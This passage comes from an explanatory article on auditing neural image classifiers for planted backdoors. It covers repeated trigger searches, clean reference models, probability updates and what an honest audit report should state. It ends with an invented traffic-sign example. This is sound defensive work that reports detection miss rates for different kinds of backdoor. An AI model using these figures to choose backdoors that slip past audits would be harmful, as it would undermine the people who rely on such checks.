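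If an auditor repeats the search with new random seeds and the same class has by far the smallest trigger every time, the alarm is unlikely to have come from a search that got stuck. But all the repeats use the same model, so a natural weakness will keep appearing too. Ten alarms from ten repeats are therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor than alarms from ten independent tests.

Clean reference models can help separate natural weaknesses from planted ones. If the reversed trigger also forces the same label in several clean models from the same pipeline, the training data are the likely cause. If it works only on the suspect model, tampering becomes more likely. One reference model isn't enough, because natural weaknesses can differ between training runs.

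Suppose a trigger that fails on all the reference models is ten times as common among flagged backdoored models as among flagged clean ones. Finding one would then raise the chance that the model has a backdoor from 6% after the first alarm to about 39%. Many auditors would reject the model at that point. Xiang and colleagues recommend replacing a flagged model with one from a more trustworthy source, and suggest that the estimated trigger could also help recognise attacks on a model already in use.

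### What a report of a pass should state

The word "pass" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. Tamang's software shows how a summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. For the X-ray run described above, its headline result was that the combined score caught 100% of the poisoned images when it flagged exactly as many images as were poisoned, a number a real auditor wouldn't know. Requiring both methods to agree, which an auditor could do, caught 61.7%.

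An honest report of a pass should include:

- the exact model file and numerical precision, and the test's version, settings and threshold
- the score itself and, for the anomaly index, the norms of all classes and whether every search found a working trigger
- the number of clean models behind the false-alarm rate, where they came from, and the confidence interval
- the miss rate for each kind of backdoor, with the number of models and the attack success rate
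- the kinds of backdoor that nobody tested
- every other test that the auditor ran on the model, including any that raised an alarm or failed to run

If the test could not have raised an alarm, as with the anomaly index on a two-class model, the auditor should report that there was no valid test.

For an invented traffic-sign model, the main finding might read:

> Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 1.4, below the threshold of 2, and all 43 searches found a working trigger. With the same settings, it passed 34 of 40 clean models from this training pipeline. It missed 3 of 40 models with a small patch that works on every class, and 31 of 40 with a patch that works on one class. If each backdoor, considered separately, had a 5% chance of being present before the test, the chance is now about 0.5% for the first kind and 4.6% for the second. We did not measure the test on warping, photo filters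 or overlays, so this result is no reason to lower the chance of those.
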